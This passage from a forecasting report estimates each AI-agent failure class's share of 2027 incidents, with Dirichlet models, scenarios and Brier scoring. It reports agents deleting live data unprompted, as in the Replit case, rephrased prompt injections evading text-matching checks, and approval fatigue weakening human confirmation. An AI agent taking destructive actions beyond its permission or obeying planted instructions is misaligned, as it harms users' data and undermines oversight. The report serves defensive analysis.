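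Permissions may not be the cause of the difference, however. A company that uses AI for more jobs will tend to give it more access and will also have more chances for something to go wrong. As in IBM's survey, a recent incident could also affect leaders' answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that this survey's definition of AI included monitoring and compliance automation as well as agents.

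Controlled tests are better evidence of cause. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit case, agents wiped live data in about half of the sessions when the software tests ran on the live database, but in none of 15 sessions when the tests ran on a temporary one. The effect is large, although 15 sessions without a wipe are consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences suggested by the incident reports. The five models caused no harm when the user had to confirm risky actions, or when software tracked where data came from and where it was going. Checks for particular text in an action were weaker, because rephrased attacks got past them. A warning after each tool output also helped if it named the hazard and its consequence, cutting Claude Sonnet 4.6's harm rate to 2%. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the harm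 rate at 83% to 98%. But someone has to know about a hazard to write the warning, so warnings will work better against repeated mistakes than new ones.

Real users will be less careful than the confirmation test implies. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns of approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them. If a person reads only one request in five, approval can stop at most a fifth of the harmful steps. Requesting approval only for irreversible steps should help, since people would have fewer requests to read.

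The records in the Agent Incident Registry aren't enough to establish how well approval works in practice. Kumar and colleagues found that only two of its records on agents that need approval to act came from actual attacks or accidents.

If an agent has its own identity, defenders can cut it off without disabling a person's account. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running agents under service accounts with strictly limited permissions. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, though, 53% of organisations logged agents' activity under a developer's identity or token. Riley reports that organisations took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised credentials. One criminal group's agents collected thousands of credentials in six hours, a tenth of that time.

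Backups reduce the loss from deletions but don't help with theft. Deletions make up at most 35% of the cases in Cyera's collection that involved no attacker. If all of those cases did the same harm on average and backups cut the harm from deletions by 90%, the total harm from these cases would fall by at most about a third.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking where components came from, using digital signatures, and monitoring components continuously. Checking a component once is not enough, because its publisher can change it later. In Cequence's survey, 14% of companies let agents connect to outside tools through MCP without restriction. Among those that used an approved list, 49% had a dedicated team maintaining it, so at most 42% of all the companies had a list maintained by a dedicated team.

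Better logging would change the recorded mix of failures more than the real mix. Investigators would recognise some apparent mistakes as hijackings and discover thefts that nobody had noticed. The recorded share of instruction hijacking could therefore rise as companies improve their logging, even if hijackings became no more common.

### What happened when a database became private by default

Companies don't have to change their habits if the product they install is safe from the start. The database program MongoDB is a useful precedent, because early versions accepted connections from anywhere without a password, much like many agent tool servers today.

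In July 2015, John Matherly, founder of the device search engine Shodan, counted nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases that anyone on the internet could open. By December he counted at least 35,000. MongoDB's main Linux packages had accepted only local connections by default since version 2.6 in 2014, and version 3.6 made that the default for all copies in late 2017. Even so, in July 2020 an extortionist left ransom notes on 22,900 databases that had no password. In early 2026, the security company Flare found about 3,100 open databases, and nearly half had already been attacked.

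The number of open databases fell 91% in about ten years, from 35,000 to 3,100, or roughly 21% a year. The decline was slower at first, averaging no more than about 9% a year up to 2020, when at least 22,900 databases were still open. The safer default doesn't explain the whole decline. Some owners closed their databases after the attacks, others moved to hosted services, and the scans may have used different methods.

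Some databases stayed exposed after the default changed because old installations kept their old settings and some owners of newer versions turned the protection off. In 2015, Matherly found that many of the exposed databases were running a version with the safe default. An owner who wants a program on another machine to use a database has to open it to network connections, and it is easy to do that without adding a password.

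Agent software could improve faster, because many agent tool servers are short-lived and their replacements would come with the newer settings. But open-source agents share MongoDB's weakness, since their owners control the settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from the spread of OpenClaw that developers alone can't enforce narrow permissions on such systems.

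### Which classes would shrink first

A class should shrink early if one vendor can fix it for many customers, if owners notice the harm, and if the protection doesn't make the agent less useful. Taking the rate per agent run, these conditions suggest the following order:

1. **Unprompted harmful action.** Owners notice deleted data at once, and vendors can separate test systems from live ones for everybody, as Replit did. Newer models also seem to make fewer of these mistakes.
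2. **Software flaws.** Vendors can patch the agents they host, and companies already have routines for patching the rest, although they are slow.
3. **Access and configuration failures.** Safer defaults will reduce missing logins on new systems, but old servers, stolen credentials and excessive permissions will take longer to fix.
4. **Supply-chain compromise.** Stores can remove malicious components, but someone has to keep checking every update, and customers want a wide choice of tools.
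5. **Instruction hijacking.** No complete fix exists, victims may not notice the theft, and the surest protections take away access that makes the agent useful.

Deliberate misuse falls outside this order because it doesn't depend on how well agent owners protect their agents.

The order of the middle three is uncertain. For example, a company that runs its own agents and never updates them would see little improvement in software flaws. There is better evidence that mistakes will shrink before hijackings do, because a simple change of setup prevented the Replit deletion in tests by Wang and colleagues, while defences against hijacking have to work against attackers who adapt.

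### Whether new adopters cancel the gains

Experienced companies may improve while the average incident rate stays the same, because new companies keep arriving with poor controls. Suppose a company has 10 incidents per 1,000 agents in its first year and the rate halves every year after that. If the number of companies using agents doubles each year, half of them are always in their first year, and the average rate settles at 6.7. If growth slowed to 20% a year, the average would eventually fall to 2.9.

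This objection is strong while agent use is growing fast, but the example assumes that every newcomer starts at the same rate. Someone who installs an agent in 2027 will get that year's model and default settings, which should be safer than those of 2025. The example also counts all companies equally, though experienced ones probably run more agents.

A more serious problem is that defenders may not improve much with experience. Every organisation in Cequence's survey had at least 1,000 employees, and 46% were already expanding agents across several departments, yet only a third of the sample kept permissions narrow. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Companies have been patching software for much longer than they have been controlling agents, yet the share of listed flaws they fixed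 still fell in 2025.

It is therefore reasonable to assume in a one-year forecast that vendors will improve the protections they build in and that customers will change little about the protections left to them. This would change the mix only modestly. If unprompted harmful actions cause 35% of the harm and better defaults cut that harm by 30%, every other class's share is multiplied by 1.12, so a class with 12% of the harm would rise to about 13%.

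## A worked forecast for 2027

The central forecast is that agents' own mistakes will trigger 32% (range 16% to 50%) of recorded incidents in 2027, more than any other class of failure. If incidents are weighted by plausible losses, deliberate misuse ranks first. Many of the inputs are guesses, each labelled as a judgement so that readers can substitute their own.

### The question and how to settle it

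This section forecasts what share of incidents each of the six failure classes will trigger. It counts only incidents that first become public during 2027, in which a deployed generative agent acted and harm occurred.

Forecasters can use the Agent Incident Registry to settle this forecast. Kumar and colleagues review the live registry every week and keep later updates separate from the version they analysed, so a forecaster can name a version in advance. The version of 31 March 2028 would allow three months for late additions. Forecasters would use the registry's labels to determine whether the harm was real and whether the agent acted. The curators flagged the causal role as debatable in 65 of the 380 records in which they say the agent acted, but letting forecasters dispute the labels after the results are in would be worse than accepting them.

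Other monitors would need an extra rule about harm. OECD's *Gartner Warns of Rising Security Incidents in Generative AI Applications by 2028* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, records only that a consultancy published a prediction.

Requiring that the agent acted excludes cases in which it was only a target, such as a theft through an exposed server, so the shares will understate break-ins.

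The registry sorts triggers into eight families, none of which matches access and configuration failure. The question therefore needs a conversion rule:

| Registry's family | Failure class |
|---|---|
| No-adversary autonomous action | Unprompted harmful action |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instruction hijacking |
| Direct prompt injection | Instruction hijacking if an outsider typed it, deliberate misuse if the operator did |
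| Malicious component | Supply-chain compromise |
| Conventional vulnerability | Software flaw if a programming error let the attacker in, otherwise access and configuration failure |
| Misuse | Deliberate misuse |
| Physical environment, other | Whichever class the trigger rule gives |

The last row takes a lot of work, because 113 of the 487 records are in the "other" family. Two people should classify every case separately, without seeing the forecast, and a third should settle their disagreements. They should exclude agents that were under evaluation. If fewer than 30 cases qualify, or the registry closes, the question is void.

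### The starting estimate

Of the registry's 81 qualifying cases, 54% are attacks, 42% are accidents and 4% (three cases) are disclosures or demonstrations. In one of those three, Copilot returned private code and working credentials from its cache. Counting all three as attacks is a judgement, and it makes the split 58% attacks and 42% accidents.

The forecast treats that split as if it came from 20 cases instead of 81, because the bias in what the registry records could change, for example if a new law makes companies report accidents. A constant bias would not matter, since the forecast is about what the registry will record. With 81 fair observations, the 90% range for accidents would be about 33% to 51%. With 20, it is about 25% to 60%, close to the 28% to 61% that a twofold difference in publicity would produce. The choice of 20 is a judgement based on that match.

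Data on human insiders would suggest a lower figure for accidents. According to Forrester's *Cybersecurity Trends*, insiders account for 25% of data breaches, and a third of those are malicious. Insiders who meant no harm therefore account for about 17% of breaches. But breach figures leave out deletions, so this is only a reason to take the lower half of the range seriously.

The 58% for attacks then has to be divided among five classes. Breach reports are only partly relevant to this split, so their evidence counts as ten pseudo-observations, which are imaginary cases used to represent how much weight an opinion gets. Exploited flaws and abused credentials are the first step in 44% of Verizon's breaches, which suggests giving four of the ten to software flaws and access failures together. How to divide the remaining six is mostly a matter of judgement.

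| Failure class | Pseudo-observations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access and configuration failure | 2.4 | 60% of the four, from breach reports |
| Software flaw | 1.6 | 40% of the four, from breach reports |
| Instruction hijacking | 1.5 | 2 of 10 attacks collected by Wang and colleagues, lowered because they left out malicious owners |
| Supply-chain compromise | 2.0 | Judgement |
| Deliberate misuse | 2.5 | Judgement, since an agent acts in every such case |

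A Dirichlet distribution can hold all of this. It describes uncertainty about a set of shares that must add up to 100%. Each class gets a number that works like a count of cases already seen, and then

expected share of a class = its number ÷ the total of all the numbers

A larger total makes the forecast more certain. Numbers of 2 and 3 give the same expected shares as 200 and 300, but far wider ranges.

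Adding the ten pseudo-observations to the 20 cases would be a mistake. It would push attacks from 58% to 72%, although the ten carry no information about how common attacks are. They should only divide the attackers' part of the 20, which is 11.6. Hijacking gets 15% of 11.6, or 1.7, and the full set is:

| Failure class | Dirichlet number | Starting share |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted harmful action | 8.4 | 42.0% |
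| Instruction hijacking | 1.7 | 8.7% |
| Access and configuration failure | 2.8 | 13.9% |
| Software flaw | 1.9 | 9.3% |
| Supply-chain compromise | 2.3 | 11.6% |
| Deliberate misuse | 2.9 | 14.5% |
| Total | 20.0 | 100% |

### Adjusting for 2027

These shares describe the past few years. The 2027 forecast multiplies each one by three factors, for exposure, attackers' costs and defenders' maturity. Only differences between classes matter, so a multiplier of 1 means that harm from a class grows at the same rate as the use of agents.

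| Failure class | Exposure | Attackers' costs | Defenders | Product | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted harmful action | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 32% |
| Instruction hijacking | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.32 | 12% |
| Access and configuration failure | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 13% |
| Software flaw | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Supply-chain compromise | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 14% |
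| Deliberate misuse | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 19% |

For unprompted harmful action, 42.0 × 0.70 is 29.4. The six results add up to 91.9, and 29.4 is 32% of that.

All 18 multipliers are judgements, but two are based partly on arithmetic. The 1.25 for software flaws is the effect of a doubling in zero-days, and the 0.7 for mistakes assumes that better default settings prevent 30% of them. The other defender multipliers follow the order in which the classes seem likely to shrink. Hijacking and supply-chain attacks get 1.2 for exposure because they can grow faster than use, while misuse gets 0.8 because it depends on criminals' agents rather than on how many agents companies run.

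The 0.7 is meant to cover only the extra fall in mistakes relative to the other classes. It is above 0.5, even though agents' error rate per run could fall by half or more, because newer models also resist planted instructions better and break-ins don't multiply just because an installed agent runs more often.

### Three scenarios

The central case assumes present trends continue. The cheap-exploitation scenario raises the multipliers for attackers' costs to 1.5 for hijacking, 2 for software flaws and 3 for deliberate misuse. The safer-defaults scenario lowers the multipliers for defenders to 0.5 for mistakes, 0.6 for software flaws and access failures, 0.7 for supply-chain compromise and 0.8 for hijacking. Everything else stays the same. These values are also judgements.

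| Failure class | Present trends | Cheap exploitation | Safer defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted harmful action | 32% (16–50) | 25% (10–42) | 29% (13–46) |
| Instruction hijacking | 12% (2–24) | 13% (3–26) | 13% (3–26) |
| Access and configuration failure | 13% (3–26) | 10% (2–21) | 11% (2–23) |
| Software flaw | 10% (2–21) | 12% (2–24) | 10% (2–21) |
| Supply-chain compromise | 14% (3–27) | 11% (2–23) | 13% (3–26) |
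| Deliberate misuse | 19% (6–34) | 29% (13–46) | 24% (10–40) |

The figures in brackets are 80% ranges, so the result for a class should fall below its range about one time in ten and above it about as often. The ranges are wider than a Dirichlet total of 20 would give because the multipliers are uncertain. I lowered the total to 14 to reflect this, which is another judgement. If about 80 incidents qualify in 2027, chance variation in which incidents happen widens the ranges further, as if the total were 12.

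Deliberate misuse causes more harm than mistakes in the cheap-exploitation scenario. With the other inputs at their central values, this happens once the scenario's multiplier for attackers' costs passes about 2.5. Under safer defaults, misuse causes almost as much harm as mistakes, because owners' settings don't restrain a criminal's agent. It would cause more if the defaults prevented about 59% of mistakes instead of half.

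Unprompted harmful action is the largest of the five classes other than misuse in every scenario, with about 35% to 40% of the incidents in those five. This result is more dependable than its lead over all six classes.

### From incidents to harm

Turning the central case into shares of harm requires an average loss for each class, which the records don't include, so the weights in the next table are illustrative. They give the loss per registry record, not per victim, with the average mistake set at 1.

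| Failure class | Share of incidents | Loss weight | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted harmful action | 32% | 1 | 13% |
| Instruction hijacking | 12% | 2 | 10% |
| Access and configuration failure | 13% | 2 | 11% |
| Software flaw | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Supply-chain compromise | 14% | 3 | 18% |
| Deliberate misuse | 19% | 5 | 40% |

The weight of 3 for supply-chain compromise comes from Verizon's insurance claims data, where the median supply-chain loss is three times the overall median. Deliberate misuse gets a weight of 5 because each record covers a whole campaign, and one campaign hit at least 17 organisations. The weights of 2 reflect a guess that attackers pick targets worth more than what an agent breaks by accident.

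With these weights, mistakes no longer cause the most harm, and smaller weights would also be enough to displace them. Deliberate misuse overtakes mistakes once its average loss is 1.7 times as large, and supply-chain compromise does so at 2.3 times. If misuse is left out, supply-chain compromise causes 29% of the remaining harm and mistakes cause 22%. Cyber losses are so uneven that one very large case could reverse either ranking in a given year.

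### The inputs that matter most

The forecast shares of incidents depend most on the starting split between attacks and accidents. If accidents started at 28% instead of 42%, their 2027 share would be 20%, slightly behind deliberate misuse. If they started at 61%, their 2027 share would be 50%.

The pseudo-observations for deliberate misuse come next. Giving that class one of the ten instead of 2.5 would lower its share to 8%, and giving it four would raise it to 30%. Relying on a guess here is uncomfortable because the registry's count of misuse cases also depends on how many attacks by criminals' agents its curators choose to include.

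The argument over software flaws and weak access settings matters much less. If flaws account for half of those break-ins instead of a third, their overall share rises only from 8% to 13%. A forecaster with a spare week should read the registry's 44 attack records and sort them by trigger before refining any estimate of how many flaws attackers will exploit.

The loss weight for deliberate misuse affects the shares of harm more than any of these. Lowering it from 5 to 2 cuts misuse's share from 40% to 21%, about level with supply-chain compromise.

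### Published predictions

Gartner and Forrester, two consultancies that sell research to technology executives, have published several predictions about AI and security. The best known, from Gartner, has kept its 25% figure but changed its meaning. In December 2024, Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to* (2024) reported Gartner's forecast that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches would be traced to "AI agent abuse", by outsiders or malicious insiders. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by the same year "25% of breaches will vector through agent-based attack surfaces". It attributed this to poor machine identities and a lack of context-aware policy controls.

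A malicious employee who misuses an agent clearly counts under the earlier wording but may not under the later one. Neither wording covers an agent that deletes a database by mistake. The later wording also names weak controls as the cause, though they often only enable an attack that starts some other way.

Gartner's percentage also can't be compared directly with the shares forecast here, because it is a share of all breaches, not just incidents involving agents. A quarter of the breaches in Verizon's latest report would be about 5,700, while the registry has 81 qualifying cases from more than four years. For Gartner to be right, either agent-related breaches must become far more common, or most of them must never appear in public records as agent-related.

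As of early December 2026, only one of the consultancies' predictions is about to come due:

- **End of 2026.** Forrester's *Predictions 2026* states: "An agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals."
- **"By 2027".** Gartner (2025) expects more than 40% of AI-related data breaches to come from "the improper use of generative AI (GenAI) across borders". In another prediction, Gartner (2025) expects agents to cut "the time it takes to exploit account exposures by 50%".
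- **"Through 2027".** According to Gartner's *Predicts 2026*, abuses of task-driven AI agents will cost four times as much as abuses of multiagent systems.
- **During 2027.** Forrester predicts that "an AI-generated bug or regression will cause a global outage across multiple industries", as reported by Gibson (2026), in *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend*.
- **"By 2028".** Gartner (2026) expects 25% of companies' generative AI applications to have "at least five minor security incidents per year", up from 9% in 2025. Half of all incident response effort will go to incidents involving custom-built AI applications, according to Gartner (2026).

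"By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of the year, so the deadline for those two predictions may be weeks or a year away.

Forrester's 2026 prediction is fairly specific, but it requires both a breach caused by an AI agent and dismissals over it. Meta's support assistant let attackers take over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts in 2026, which qualifies as the breach if the assistant counts as an agent. Dismissals are harder to confirm than a breach because a company has little reason to announce that it fired someone over an agent's failure.

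The outage prediction is closest to the bad year that a shared fault could cause, but such an outage might not count toward the 2027 question. It would not count if an engineer reviewed and released faulty code that a model wrote, because no agent would have acted. If a coding agent released the code on its own, the outage would count as an unprompted harmful action, but it would be only one record in the registry, however many industries it stopped.

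Of these predictions, only Gartner's 40% is a share by cause, but sending data across a border isn't a trigger in the sense used here. An employee could do it by pasting a file into a chatbot, or an attacker could do it through a hijacked agent. None of the predictions comes with a probability, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters were 60% or 95% sure.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. For each incident,

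Brier score = sum over the six classes of (forecast share − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the class of failure that triggered the incident and 0 for the other five. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The forecaster's result for the year is the average score over all qualifying incidents.

Suppose an incident turns out to be an unprompted harmful action. The central forecast gave that class 0.32, so its score is

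(0.32 − 1)² + 0.12² + 0.13² + 0.10² + 0.14² + 0.19² = 0.56

If the incident were a hijacking instead, the score would be 0.96. An uninformed forecaster who gave each of the six classes equal probability would score 0.83 on every incident.

Nobody can get an average score near zero on this question, because even someone who knew the year's exact shares couldn't tell which class each incident would belong to. If mistakes ended the year at 40%, access failures and misuse at 15% each, and the other three classes at 10% each, the best possible average for a fixed set of shares would be 0.765. The central forecast would score 0.775. The gap of 0.01 comes from getting the shares wrong, so it is a fairer measure of the forecast than the full score.

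The ranges can be checked separately by counting how many contain the final share. If they are well calibrated, about five of the six should. Six out of six would not prove much, since very wide ranges would always contain it.

### Revising it each quarter

Forecasters can add new cases directly to the Dirichlet numbers. Cases that surface in the same quarter may share a cause or a publisher, so it is reasonable to count each as half a case, though this is again a judgement.

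Suppose the registry has 20 qualifying cases by the end of March 2027, and ten of them are unprompted harmful actions. That class starts with a weight of 4.5 out of a total of 14. Each of the 20 cases counts as half, so the class gains 5 and the total gains 10. The forecast for the rest of the year is therefore 9.5 out of 24, or about 40%. The annual share counts the recorded cases in full because they are certain. If 60 more cases follow, about 24 of them should be in this class, for an annual total of about 34 out of 80, or 42%.

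Evidence from outside the registry should change the multipliers instead. VulnCheck recorded 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. If it records 60 in the first half of 2027, the cheap-exploitation value for software flaws becomes more credible than the central one. A new rule requiring companies to report destructive mistakes would be a reason to raise the forecast share for mistakes, because more of them would reach the registry.

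If a wave of attacks by criminals' agents has already added ten cases to the registry, forecasters should not also raise the multiplier for deliberate misuse because of it, since that would count the same attacks twice. They should also keep and score every dated version of the forecast, so that a good revision in November doesn't hide a poor forecast in January.
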